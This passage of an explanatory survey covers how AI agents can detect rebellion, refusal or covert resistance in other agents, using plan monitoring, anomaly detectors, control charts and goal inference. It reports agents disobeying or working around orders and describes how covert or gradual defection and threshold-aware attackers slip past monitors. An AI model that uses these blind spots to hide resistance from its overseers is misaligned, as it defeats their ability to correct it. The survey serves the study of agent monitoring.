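# How an AI agent can detect rebellion in other agents and act on what it finds

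## What rebellion means and why an agent would look for it

An AI agent is a program, sometimes with a robot body, that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal. Many agents work alongside others. Warehouse robots share aisles, software agents hand each other subtasks, and people give orders to both. Sooner or later, one of them resists what another wants. It may refuse, argue, do the job in a way nobody asked for, or only pretend to do it. Some AI researchers call all of this behaviour "rebellion", though most of it looks nothing like the robot uprisings of science fiction. An agent detects rebellion when it works out, from what another agent does and says, that the other is resisting. The agent doing the detecting is the observer, and the one it watches, which may be a machine or a person, is the observed agent.

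*R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) traces the term "rebel agent" to a 2014 paper by Alexandra Coman and Héctor Muñoz-Avila on characters in digital games, where a player might order a "lawful good" character to steal something and a sensible character would balk. Aha and Coman (2017), both at the US Naval Research Laboratory, widened the idea to AI agents in general in *The AI Rebellion*. Their short paper is mostly a defence of machines that can say no. It ends with questions for later work, including how an AI agent could "model and detect rebellion in others", how it could use the result in deciding what to do, and what ethical problems this would raise.

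Later work in the same line has mainly been about building agents that rebel. The agents in *R-HTN*, for instance, decide when to depart from their own orders, but they don't watch other agents for signs of doing the same. An answer to the 2017 question has to be assembled largely from fields that rarely deal with rebel agents, such as plan recognition (working out a plan from the actions that carry it out), anomaly detection, game theory and the study of human protest.

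### What counts as rebellion

Aha and Coman define a rebel agent as an AI agent that can object to or reject the goals or courses of action that other agents assign to it, or challenge their attitudes or behaviour more generally. They call the agent it rebels against the Interactor. The Interactor can be a human or a machine, and can be the rebel's commander, operator or teammate.

A rebel agent is one that can rebel, though it may do what others ask most of the time. An observer therefore needs to judge separately whether an agent would ever rebel and whether it is rebelling now. A long record of obedience is weak evidence that an agent would never rebel if it has not yet received an order it objects to.

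Aha and Coman expect the rebel to collaborate with the Interactor and to share at least some of its goals, so the rebel is not necessarily an opponent. They use "rebellion" as an umbrella term for reluctance, protest, refusal and similar attitudes. Their examples follow a character named Cara through her life. As a small child, she says no to her parents. As an engineer, she refuses to continue a project until her supervisor delays the release, because a flaw could endanger users' lives. Later she leads a social protest campaign. An observer that correctly labelled each episode as rebellion would still not know whether to oppose Cara or help her.

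*AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) kept much the same definition a year later, but its limits are unclear. *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) interprets it as including unintentional disobedience, such as when a robot misunderstands a command. *Disobedience in normative multi-agent systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "disobedience" for intentional violations of a norm. The narrower sense is more useful to an observer because it separates a robot that misheard an order, and needs to hear it again, from one that objects to the order and would still refuse if it were repeated.

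An agent's intent isn't visible from outside. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) includes examples of a household robot that brings no sandwich because its battery is empty, and another that brings none because there is no food in the house. Unless the robot gives its reason, the owner sees the same result in both cases, and would also see it if the robot objected to bringing a sandwich.

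### Three dimensions, and one that is missing

Aha and Coman sort rebellions along three dimensions, one of which is expression. Cara's anger as a small child is explicit rebellion. As a student, she rebels implicitly in a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment by declining to go along with the majority's wrong answer. She criticises nobody and protests only by answering differently, so an observer who doesn't know what the others answered can't notice the protest.

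*The Ideal Rebellion* (Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues, 2018) uses "implicit" differently, for a disagreement that stays inside the agent. This difference is important for detection because, unlike the student in the experiment, an agent that disagrees only in private leaves nothing to observe until the disagreement changes what it does.

Rebellion also varies in focus. An inward-oriented rebel resists a change to its own behaviour, as the child does. An outward-oriented rebel objects to what the Interactor does, as Cara does when she leads the protest campaign. Someone who monitors only whether an agent finishes its tasks could miss outward rebellion, since the agent may well finish them on time.

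The remaining dimension is who starts the exchange. Rebellion is reactive when it responds to a request from the Interactor and proactive when the rebel raises an issue unprompted, as the engineer does over the unsafe release. Aha and Coman call inward, reactive rebellion "non-compliance" and inward, proactive rebellion "non-conformity". Reactive rebellion is probably easier to detect than proactive rebellion because it follows a request, and the observer can compare the agent's behaviour before and after that request.

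None of these dimensions captures whether the rebel is honest about what it is doing, which is what a detector most needs to know. The student in Asch's experiment, for example, is an implicit rebel but hides nothing. A detector therefore needs to distinguish open refusal, which the agent declares, from covert resistance, in which the agent pretends to comply. Coman and Aha come close to this distinction with what they call counternarrative intelligence, an agent's ability to produce alternative narratives that support or justify its rebellion, "either sincerely or deceptively". Because the narrative may be deceptive, an observer can't simply take a rebel's explanation at face value.

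### What an observer can see at each stage

The framework also divides a rebellion into four stages, although Aha and Coman allow that some may intertwine or be missing.

Pre-rebellion covers whatever leads up to the episode. Cara, by now on a long-standing team, watches how her colleagues cope with their work. An agent moving towards rebellion may show it outwardly, for example through displays of emotion, but it may not. An observer can often watch the situation instead. If Cara's colleagues are plainly exhausted, she is more likely to refuse on their behalf, whatever her expression shows.

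In deliberation the agent weighs whether to rebel, or whether to stop a rebellion already under way. Cara, for example, asks herself if her teammates can take on one more task. An observer can't see this deliberation and has to reconstruct it from the factors that go into it. Aha and Coman split these into motivating factors, which supply the drive (in the protest campaign, Cara's conviction that her group's rights are going unprotected), and supporting factors, which help settle whether and how the agent acts on that drive. One supporting factor, taken from research on human protest, is efficacy, the expectation that rebelling will have the desired effect. The 2018 version of the framework, as Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues summarise it, adds inhibiting factors that hold an agent back. An agent with a grievance can stay quiet because it expects a protest to achieve nothing, so silence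 is poor evidence that an agent is content.

Execution offers the most to see. A refusal may come in words, in gestures or in physical behaviour; Boggs and colleagues describe a hand-held tool for a tiling task that refuses to drop a tile in the wrong place. But what is visible can still mislead. In one of the *R-HTN* experiments, five simulated drones fly to destinations on a grid dotted with hazard zones that appear and disappear. The compliant drones ignore the zones and take the route the user expects. The "adaptive" drones, which count as rebels because a standing rule against entering the zones overrides the expected route, go round. Out of five destinations the adaptive drones reached between 4 and 4.5 on average and the compliant ones only 2 to 3, with hazard crossings draining their energy. An observer who judged obedience by destinations reached would have picked out the rebels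 as the most obedient drones in the air. (This is a mild sort of rebellion, admittedly. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo themselves note that a rule against hazard zones could be an ordinary safety constraint.)

Post-rebellion is the stage in which the rebel responds to other agents' reactions to its rebellion and either repeats its objection or lets it go. Aha and Coman cite experiments in which a robot's objections to a task became increasingly intense. At this stage an observer can learn how the agent behaves under pressure, and an observer that is also the Interactor can apply that pressure itself.

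Boggs and colleagues built a simulated drone that goes through most stages of rebellion openly. Its operator orders it to drop herbicide on an invasive plant, and the drone sees an endangered plant nearby. It uses a weighted random draw to decide whether to rebel. If it rebels, it sends the operator a message giving its reason and any alternative goals it can come up with. If the operator insists, the drone draws again and either complies or drops the goal and automatically refuses it from then on. The drone has no pre-rebellion stage, so the operator gets no warning, but once the message arrives, little is left to detect. Detection is harder when an agent sends no message or a false one.

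### Why an observer would want to know

The plainest reason for an agent to look for rebellion is that its own plan depends on the other agent. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) gives a search-and-rescue example. A user sends a rescue vehicle to fetch a victim named John before his deadline runs out. One version of the vehicle, which looks for any rescue that would improve the overall result, detours to pick up Sheila, and John's deadline passes. Whether or not the detour was right, the rest of the rescue team needs to know about it quickly, because somebody else might still reach John.

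A refusal may also carry information that the observer lacks. Aha and Coman think that some difference in what the two sides know is usually at the root of a rebellion. Take the warehouse robot in Boggs and colleagues, which is helping a person carry a large package. The person is walking backwards, the robot sees an obstacle behind them, and it stops. If the person takes the halt for a fault and keeps pulling, they may fall over the very thing the robot stopped for. (Why agents refuse, and when they are right to, is a large subject of its own.)

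Rebellion can also be a sign that a rule needs reform. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues discuss activists who post images that a social media platform bans as explicit, to promote breast cancer self-examination and the acceptance of breastfeeding. The activists want the platform to see them do it. In the proposed compliance system, the institution still sanctions the protesters but also records the protest as a signal that the rule may need reform. They argue that detecting a violation is not enough, because widespread disobedience can be a symptom of rules that no longer serve their purpose. An observer that treats every violation as a fault to correct would miss this information.

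The other agent may also do harm. Mirsky and Stone distinguish motives that assist the robot's handler, motives unrelated to the handler, and motives that work against the handler. A guide robot might take a detour to refuel so that it can work longer, or to gather research data with its sensors, and the two detours would look alike to a bystander. Acting on any of these motives counts as rebellion under the broad definition, but only an adversarial motive makes the rebel an enemy. Unfortunately, agents with something to hide are also likely to choose a time when they won't be noticed. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues give the example of a house robot with a low battery that goes off to charge instead of fetching a third beer, when its owner may be too drunk to notice.

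### A late stock count, and the terms for describing it

Suppose a coordinator agent manages a warehouse's inventory and assigns stock counts to a worker agent. The counts arrive on schedule for a while, then start arriving late. The worker may be compliant but slowed by a blocked aisle. It may be objecting, and holding back because it thinks something about the task is wrong. Or it may be secretly undermining the work while appearing busy and loyal. Each possibility calls for a different response, but the coordinator can't tell from the lateness alone which one is true.

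An agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the action it takes, or the odds of each action, in every situation it may face. The coordinator can't look up the worker's policy, so it has to guess it from the counts. A *type* is one such guess. It combines a hypothesis about what kind of agent the worker is with a prediction of how that kind of agent acts. The types in the warehouse are "compliant", "objecting" and "undermining".

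Agents of different types can act the same way for a long time before their behavior differs. In the search-and-rescue example, one version of the vehicle avoids hazardous areas and otherwise sticks to its assignment. Another also avoids them, but looks for more people to save as long as this doesn't endanger the assigned rescue. Both take the same route to John, so an observer can tell them apart only afterwards, when the second goes on to collect a third victim, Max, and the first doesn't.

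The coordinator's *belief* is the set of probabilities it gives to all the types, unlike an everyday belief, which a person either holds or doesn't. Each new count, late or punctual, shifts these probabilities.

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to another agent and to predict its behaviour from them. A coordinator with this ability can record that the worker is late and also consider what the worker might know or want that would make lateness a sensible choice. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) treats theory of mind as a requirement for assistive robots such as robotic guides, which must anticipate what their handlers will do. Aha and Coman (2017) do little more to answer their own question than mention agents by Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton (2011) that use theory of mind to decide whether to tell a person that they are deviating from expected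 behaviour.

The coordinator raises a *false alarm* when it flags a worker that is not rebelling. A *miss* is a failure to flag a worker that is objecting or undermining. If the coordinator flags every late count, it will have few misses but probably a great many false alarms. Never flagging anything would avoid false alarms but miss every rebel. How many mistakes of each kind to expect depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of all workers that are rebelling. If hardly any workers rebel, most late counts may come from compliant workers stuck behind blocked aisles, even though a rebelling worker is far more likely to be late than a compliant one.

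## Noticing that an agent has departed from what was expected

The warehouse coordinator can tell that a count is late only because it knows when the count was due. Any method for detecting resistance likewise needs a description of what the observed agent would do if it were not resisting. The coordinator could get that description from the schedule the worker accepted, a model that predicts what a compliant worker would do in today's conditions, or the worker's own record.

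These sources can disagree. A worker that has always been twenty minutes late breaks its schedule every day and never departs from its own record. If an aisle is blocked, a good model predicts a late count, and a punctual one would be the surprise. (Perhaps the worker skipped the shelves it couldn't reach.)

### Commitments and shared plans

Teammates usually have an agreement, and an observer that knows it can check their conduct against it. Kaminka and Tambe (2011, work dating from 2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, built such a check for helicopter pilot agents in a battlefield simulation. In one mission, three helicopters were to fly to a waypoint, where two attackers would land and wait while a scout went ahead to find the enemy. One attacker's sensor failed, so it did not detect the waypoint and flew on with the scout. In another run, an attacker missed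 the scout's radio call and stayed on the ground indefinitely while the other two continued the mission.

None of the pilots noticed either failure, since each took the others' silence to mean that all was well. People watching the screen noticed quickly because they could see that teammates who should have been acting together were not. They didn't need to know the correct plan to see this.

Socially attentive monitoring gives an agent an approximate way to notice when a teammate has departed from what was expected. In a team of pilots, for example, the pilots choose from a tree of plans. The mission is at the top, team plans such as "fly the route" or "wait at the waypoint" are below it, and plans that each pilot picks individually are at the bottom. For each teammate, the monitoring agent marks every plan that would produce the behaviour it sees. It then compares the results from the top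 of the tree down and reports a failure if two teammates are carrying out different team plans. It stops before comparing individual plans because pilots are free to differ on those.

One behaviour often fits several plans. An attacker on the ground may be waiting at the waypoint, or headquarters may have ordered it to halt. Kaminka and Tambe rank the possible interpretations by *coherence*, the number of agents divided by the number of different plans they are following. Three pilots have a coherence of 3 if they all follow one plan and 1 if each follows a different plan. The monitor picks the most coherent interpretation, on the assumption that teammates are trying to work together and seldom disagree.

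For a team that doesn't split into sub-teams, Kaminka and Tambe prove that this rule never raises a false alarm, as long as the monitor's list of possible plans for each teammate always includes the real one. The rule does miss some failures. They went through all eight combinations of pilots seeing or missing the waypoint, six of which leave the team divided. A monitoring attacker caught four of the six. In both cases it missed, it had misread the scout, which flies forward whether or not it has seen the waypoint. Picking the least coherent reading caught all six but raised false alarms in the two cases where the team agreed. Kaminka and Tambe prove that no consistent rule based on coherence alone can avoid both kinds of error.

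One solution is to keep both readings and check with the teammates whenever the two conflict, which would have meant checking in four of the eight cases. Another is to have the whole team watch. The scout caught both of the failures that the attacker missed, because attackers fly under one plan and land under the other, so the scout could see which plan they were following. If every pair of plans has at least one teammate who acts visibly differently under the two, and the whole team watches those teammates, the team as a whole has neither false alarms nor misses.

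These are strong guarantees, but the pilots had faulty sensors and radios; they weren't rebelling or pretending to have landed. A covert rebel might pretend, and a monitor that prefers the most coherent reading would interpret its ambiguous behavior as compliance. The method also can't detect a problem that the whole team shares. When all three pilots missed the waypoint, they flew on together, and the monitor correctly found no disagreement.

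Honest teammates also disagree for short periods. Kaminka and Tambe timed how long players in simulated football took to agree on a plan again after one of them switched. In games lasting 6,000 ticks of the game clock, one group of defenders took 57.5 ticks on average when they couldn't communicate and 6.8 when they could. An observer that treated every mismatch as resistance would have flagged these players each time the team changed its plan.

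### When a departure breaks someone else's plan

Some departures from a shared plan are harmless, while others ruin it. *Computational Models of Rebel Agent Behavior for Interactive Narrative* (Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Aha, 2019) proposes a definition of betrayal that covers the ones that ruin the plan. The definition was written for characters in interactive stories, but it uses only the standard parts of a plan.

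A plan in this sense is a set of steps in which earlier steps bring about conditions that later steps need. An action threatens the plan if it undoes one of those conditions before the later step can use it. Betrayal requires two agents with a shared plan for some goal. One of them, while pursuing a different goal, does something that undoes a condition the other agent's steps depend on. (As printed, the formal definition gives both sets of steps to the same agent. This must be a slip, since the text around it describes two.)

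In one example, a prison inmate named Smith wants to be exonerated. He befriends the warden, and they agree on a plan: Smith will take part in the warden's embezzlement scheme and request a trial, the warden will approve the request, and Smith will testify. But the warden decides he would rather retire rich, and denies the request. Smith can't testify without a trial, and no other series of steps would exonerate him, so he drops the goal and concludes he has been betrayed.

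An observer that knew this plan could work out in advance that Smith's testimony depends on the warden's approval, and would notice the break in the plan as soon as the warden refused. The same reasoning can rank departures by how much damage they do. An hour's delay in a warehouse stock count disrupts no one's plan if nothing depends on the count until the evening, but it could leave a truck half empty if another agent needs the count to load it at noon.

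However, the definition also refers to the warden's new goal, which the observer can't see. If a change in the law had forced the warden to deny the request, Smith's plan would have failed in the same way without any betrayal. To tell these cases apart, the observer has to infer what the warden wants.

Later in the story, Smith takes revenge by secretly putting errors into the accounts of the embezzlement scheme so that the warden can't retire rich. As Amos-Binks and colleagues point out, nobody in these stories announces a rebellion beforehand, so the other side can learn of it only from actions. Smith's errors would be especially hard to catch, because each could pass for carelessness. The definitions are also untested as a means of detection. The 2019 paper left the models to be implemented later and proposed evaluating them by asking readers questions about the stories.

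### Testing a prediction against what the agent does

A predictive model can cover everything the observed agent does if the observer can tell when the model is wrong, whereas a shared plan covers only what the agents agreed on.

The coordinator can't tell from its belief about the worker whether any of the types it considered fits well. The belief divides probability among "compliant", "objecting" and "undermining", and the shares add up to 100% even if the worker is of a fourth type that the coordinator never thought of. "Compliant" might get 95% merely because the other two types fit even worse. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy make this point about type-based methods in general in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2019, first presented in 2015). They propose a test of whether an agent's actions are consistent with a single hypothesis, without comparing it to any alternative.

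In their illustration, an agent chooses among three actions. Before each step, the observer's hypothesis assigns a probability to each action. The last column in the table below shows one of the scores used in the test, the probability of the action taken divided by the probability of the most likely action.

| Step | Predicted probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Action taken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
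| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

The average score is 0.47. An agent that followed the hypothesis would also take unlikely actions sometimes, but it would average about 0.81 over these five steps. The observer has to decide whether the gap is too large to be due to chance.

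Albrecht and Ramamoorthy settle this by simulation:

1. At each step, the observer uses the hypothesis to draw an action that the agent might have taken in the same situation, and adds it to an invented history. It keeps one invented history as a reference and builds a further set in the same way (50 in most of the experiments).
2. It scores the agent's real history and measures how far the result is from the score of the reference.
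3. It measures the same gap for each of the other invented histories. Since the hypothesis produced all of them, these gaps show how much variation to expect when the hypothesis is true.
4. It fits a curve to those gaps, using a bell curve that can lean to one side, because early in an interaction the gaps are often lopsided.
5. It divides the height of the curve at the real gap by the height at the peak. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy treat the result as an approximate *p-value*, a measure of how surprising the real gap would be if the hypothesis were true. If it is below 0.01, the observer rejects the hypothesis.

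They first tried the test on simulated agents that acted according to random probabilities and ignored other agents' actions. The observer's hypothesis was correct in half of the interactions, each of which lasted 10,000 steps. The test was often right at close to 100% of steps, even when agents had 20 actions to choose from.

One score, however, did very badly at rejecting wrong hypotheses when used alone. It compared only how often the agent took each action overall with how often the hypothesis predicted it, and over a long run the totals for any two of these random agents even out. A warehouse worker that made the right number of counts at the wrong times could go undetected with this score alone. Adding either of the other two scores fixed the problem, although one combination needed many more observations when there were many actions.

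The test did less well on agents that react to others. In 78 simple two-player games, it was generally good at accepting correct hypotheses but had mixed results in rejecting wrong ones. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this to the test being passive. If a hypothesis is wrong only about how an agent responds to a move the other player never makes, watching the agent will not reveal the error. When they made the other player move at random, so that more of these situations came up, accuracy improved significantly, though it stayed fairly low for agents controlled by neural networks.

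For the same reason, the test will accept "compliant" for a worker that has simply never received an order it would refuse.

### Letting teammates learn what is normal

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy leave open where the hypothesis comes from. In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kazari, Shereen and Dán have the agents learn it themselves. In this kind of learning, a team learns by trial and error to earn a shared reward. The paper deals with an attacker who takes over one member and uses it to hurt the team.

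Once the team has finished learning, each agent trains a neural network to predict a given teammate's next action from only its own observations. As the team works, the agent uses these predictions to score each action the teammate takes. The score is the logarithm of the ratio in the table above, and the agent averages it over a window of recent steps. A teammate that always takes the most likely action scores 0. The action at step 1 in the table was a sixth as probable as the most likely one, so it would score about −1.8. When the average falls below a set threshold, the agent treats its teammate as compromised.

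Dividing by the highest probability adjusts the score for how uncertain the prediction was. If ten actions are equally likely, each has a probability of only 10%, but the teammate scores 0 whichever it takes. It loses points only for taking an action to which the network gave a lower probability than another.

Kazari, Shereen and Dán tested the detector in four scenarios: two battles from the video game StarCraft II, a game in which agents hunt prey, and a game in which they collect food. In some runs the attacker controlled the victim's actions directly, and in others it fed the victim false observations. They report the results as AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen attacked case as more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The AUC ranged from 0.979 to 1 when the attacker controlled actions directly. When it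 used false observations, the AUC was at least 0.96 in three scenarios and 0.873 in the food game. An attacker that knows how the detector works can try to stay under the detection threshold, but they found that the detector still limited the damage it could do.

This version works only when agents choose from a list of actions. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) adapts the method to actions chosen from a continuous range, such as the speed a robot sets for a motor. The network now predicts a bell curve centred on the expected action. For a single motor, the score is minus half the square of the number of standard deviations between the actual and expected actions, so an action two standard deviations away scores −2.

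If the bell curve describes the teammate correctly, the score has a known average of $-d/2$ and a variance of $d/2$, where $d$ is the number of quantities the teammate controls. This is true in every situation, however much the predictions themselves change, so the observer knows what normal looks like in advance. It can then keep a running total of the shortfall:

$$c_t = \max\left\{0,\; c_{t-1} + \frac{m - z_t}{\sigma} - w\right\}$$

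Here $z_t$ is the latest score, $m$ and $\sigma$ are its known average and standard deviation, and $w$ is an allowance that absorbs small deviations. The total stays near zero while the teammate acts as predicted and grows when its scores are persistently low. The detector raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. Statisticians call this method CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It can catch a run of mildly odd actions, none of which would stand out by itself. A second total tracks scores that are persistently too high, so the detector can also flag a teammate whose actions match the predictions more closely than they should. In all four test environments, the AUC was above 0.95 for the attacks that did the most harm.

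Both detectors assume that the team has stopped learning. If a teammate keeps improving, its actions will move away from the predictions even if it has not rebelled.

### Comparing an agent with its own past

An observer with neither a shared plan nor a model can still compare an agent's behavior with its own past behavior. The standard tool for this is the control chart, which comes from factory quality control. Suppose the warehouse coordinator records how long each stock count takes. It calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the times over a chosen reference period. It then sets limits at $\mu - k\sigma$ and $\mu + k\sigma$, and raises an alarm whenever the time for a new count falls outside them.

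If the counts took 40 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 4, then with $k = 3$ the limits are 28 and 52 minutes. A 55-minute count raises an alarm, and so does a 25-minute count, which might mean that the worker is skipping shelves. A larger $k$ gives fewer false alarms but more misses. For a steady process whose values follow a bell curve, $k = 3$ gives a false alarm about once in 370 observations.

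The coordinator must also decide which period to use as the reference. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied this choice with a simulated team of five agents, each made up of a language model and a database of remembered answers. Of the team's 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and ten, like a question about today's weather, had answers that changed from time to time. Each agent started with the answers to its own share of the questions and could learn the rest only by asking the others.

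In this setting the agents have to keep changing to do their job. When Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt had the agents keep the first answer they learned, accuracy on the changing questions soon fell to about 20%, no better than chance. Agents that favoured recent information did much better, but their behaviour never stabilised.

To monitor the team, the researchers converted the agents' answers into numerical form and measured how much the team's answers at each time step differed from its answers at every other step. They reduced these differences to one number per time step and plotted the numbers on a control chart.

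With fixed limits, calculated from steps 100 to 300, the chart repeatedly gave false alarms once monitoring began. The team's number drifted below the old average and broke the lower limit, although the agents were only learning. With moving limits, recalculated at each step from the previous 200 steps, the number stayed mostly within bounds. The same would happen in the warehouse if the worker found a shorter route and began finishing its counts in 25 minutes. A chart with fixed limits would raise an alarm at every count from then on. A chart with moving limits would also raise alarms at first, but they would stop as the fast counts gradually entered the reference period and lowered the average.

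Moving limits can still catch a sudden change. When one agent began answering the others with a stock phrase, the chart raised several alarms in a row. But an agent that defects gradually enough can go undetected. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and catch every such agent.

The choice of limits therefore depends on whether the behaviour ought to change. Fixed limits seem better for behaviour that learning should not change, such as a drone's obedience to a standing rule against entering hazard zones. For behaviour the agent is supposed to improve, fixed limits will probably produce so many false alarms that people start to ignore them.

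Either way, using the chart means assuming that behaviour during the reference period was acceptable. If the worker was already holding back then, the chart will show holding back as normal. The charts in the study also tracked the team as a whole, so an alarm did not identify which agent had changed. And the researchers used data from later steps to calculate each step's number, so their method would need some modification before it could be used to monitor a team live.

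### What a departure shows

An alarm from any of these methods shows that an agent's behaviour differs from a plan, a prediction or a record, but not why. In the experiments with hijacked teammates, some victims were under an attacker's direct control, while others were still trying to help the team but acting on false observations. The detector flagged both with the same score. Neither was a rebel in Aha and Coman's sense, since neither objected to anything, but an agent that did object and acted on it could produce the same score.

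Kaminka and Tambe describe a case that looks even more like a refusal. Three helicopters were supposed to take off and leave on a mission. Two left, and the third stayed hovering above the base. It detected the problem itself by comparing its own actions with those of a teammate in the same role. The hovering helicopter had failed to process its mission statement correctly, but an observer on the ground would have seen the same behavior from a pilot that understood its orders and rejected them.

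## Inferring what another agent wants and believes

An observer can try to infer what the hovering pilot believes and wants by predicting how pilots with different goals and beliefs would fly, then checking which prediction comes closest to the flight it watched. Most methods for inferring goals do some version of this, and they differ mainly in how they make the predictions and how they choose which goals to consider.

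### Planning in reverse

A planner starts with a goal and looks for actions that serve it. *Bayesian inverse planning*, which *MindZero* (2026) traces to work by Chris Baker and colleagues from 2009, starts with the actions and works back to the goal. The observer assumes that the observed agent usually picks actions that serve its goal well but sometimes slips. A common way to write this is

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a,g)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a',g)}}$$

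Here $P(a \mid s, g)$ is the chance that an agent with goal $g$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$. $Q(s,a,g)$ is the action's value, meaning how well it serves the goal, counting later steps. $\beta$ describes how reliably the agent picks the best action. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and at a very high $\beta$ it almost always picks the best action.

Suppose the warehouse worker has just scanned a shelf and can either move on to the next one or scan the same shelf again. If it wants to finish on time, suppose moving on has a value of 2 and rescanning 0. If it wants to delay the count, the values are reversed. With $\beta = 1$, the punctual worker rescans 12% of the time and the delaying worker 88%.

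Bayes' rule turns these predictions into a belief about the goal:

$$P(g \mid s, a) \propto P(g)\, P(a \mid s, g)$$

The observer multiplies each goal's prior probability by the probability of the action under that goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1. One rescan multiplies the odds of "delay" over "finish on time" by about 7.4. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is only 1.2, because an erratic worker often rescans regardless of its goal. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) describes $\beta$ as a setting that the observer adjusts to how close to optimal the agent seems. An observer that sets $\beta$ too high will treat mistakes as deliberate.

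An observer has to infer an agent's beliefs and goals together, as the formulation in *MindZero* does. Even a worker that wants to finish on time will rescan a shelf if it thinks its scanner misread the label. If a person assumed that the package-carrying robot saw only what the person saw, they would have to attribute its halt to a fault or to something the robot wanted.

This inference takes a lot of computing because the observer has to work out how an agent would plan under each set of goals and beliefs it considers, and the number of possible sets is unlimited.

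### Two late stock counts

The coordinator can skip the planning if it already has an estimate of how often each type of worker is late. Suppose it starts with the probabilities in the first row below.

| | Compliant | Objecting | Undermining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before any count | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Chance that a count is late | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Belief after one late count | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
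| Belief after two late counts | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

To get the last row, the coordinator multiplies each starting probability by the chance of two late counts. For "compliant" that is 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0090. The same calculation gives 0.0175 for "objecting" and 0.0048 for "undermining". The three results add up to 0.0313, and dividing each by that total gives 0.29, 0.56 and 0.15.

After two late counts, the coordinator has gone from 90% confidence that the worker is compliant to 71% confidence that it is resisting in some way. The late counts are much weaker evidence of whether the worker is objecting or undermining, because an objecting worker is late only slightly more often than an undermining one. Each late count multiplies the odds of objecting over undermining by just 1.25. To tell the two types apart, the coordinator needs to observe a behavior that differs more between them.

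The calculation also assumes that, for a worker of a given type, one late count doesn't make another more likely. A network fault that delays both of a day's counts breaks this assumption. If the network is down one day in ten, and a compliant worker's counts are late only then, the chance that both counts are late on a given day is 0.10, not 0.01.

The fault also delays the other types of worker. If their overall chances of being late stay at 0.50 and 0.40, the chance of two late counts in a day is about 0.28 for an objecting worker and 0.20 for an undermining one. The coordinator's belief is now 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. It trusts the worker more after two late counts than after one, because a fault always delays both, whereas an objecting worker often sends one on time.

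That case is extreme, but a milder one has nearly the same effect. If faults cause only half of a compliant worker's late counts, two late counts give 0.67, 0.26 and 0.08, almost the same belief as after one. The second count adds almost no information, so a coordinator that multiplied as usual would count the same evidence twice. It could avoid this by treating the state of the network as another unknown and checking whether other workers' counts were late that day.

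### Comparing the costs of plans

The chances of lateness in the table are invented, but an observer can calculate such chances with an ordinary planning program if it can see a series of actions and knows how much time or other resources each one takes. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner introduced this approach in 2009. Before then, according to *Partial-Order, Partially-Seen Observations of Fluents or Actions for Plan Recognition as Planning* (2019), plan recognition relied on specialised algorithms and handwritten libraries of plans. A library is poorly suited to detecting rebellion because its author would have to think of every form of sabotage in advance. Ramírez and Geffner's method needs only a list of possible goals and a description of the available actions.

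In the original version, a goal could explain the observations only if one of the cheapest plans for reaching it included them all. In 2010 Ramírez and Geffner relaxed this to allow for agents that don't plan perfectly. As *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) explains, the newer version compares two costs for each goal:

$$\Delta(g) = c(o, g) - c(\bar{o}, g)$$

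The first is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches $g$ and includes the observed actions $o$. The second is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches $g$ without matching them. If acting as observed was the cheaper way to reach a goal, that goal becomes more likely. The chance of the observations under each goal is

$$P(o \mid g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \Delta(g)}}$$

Say the worker has to count the shelves in aisle 7. It can get there through aisle 3 in 10 minutes, past the loading dock in 14, or around the outside of the building in 20. The coordinator sees it go past the loading dock. If the worker only wants to do the count, this route took 4 minutes longer than the fastest one, so $\Delta = 4$. But the worker may also want to keep out of aisle 3 because people are working there. Then its only alternative is the 20-minute route, so $\Delta = -6$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability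 of the observed route is 0.12 if the worker only wants to do the count and 0.95 if it also wants to avoid aisle 3. A coordinator that had given the second goal a 10% probability would now give it 47%.

Both kinds of worker complete the count, so the coordinator could not have told them apart by the result. Planning researchers call a goal that includes conditions to meet along the way a *temporally extended goal*. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) adapts goal recognition to such goals. Its method handles actions with uncertain outcomes and runs the planner once per goal, while Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method has to run it twice.

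This inference can be wrong if the observer's map is inaccurate. If a fallen pallet had blocked aisle 3 and the coordinator didn't know, a fully compliant worker would have taken the same detour, and the coordinator would have mistaken the detour for a sign of an objection.

### When the observed agent is watching too

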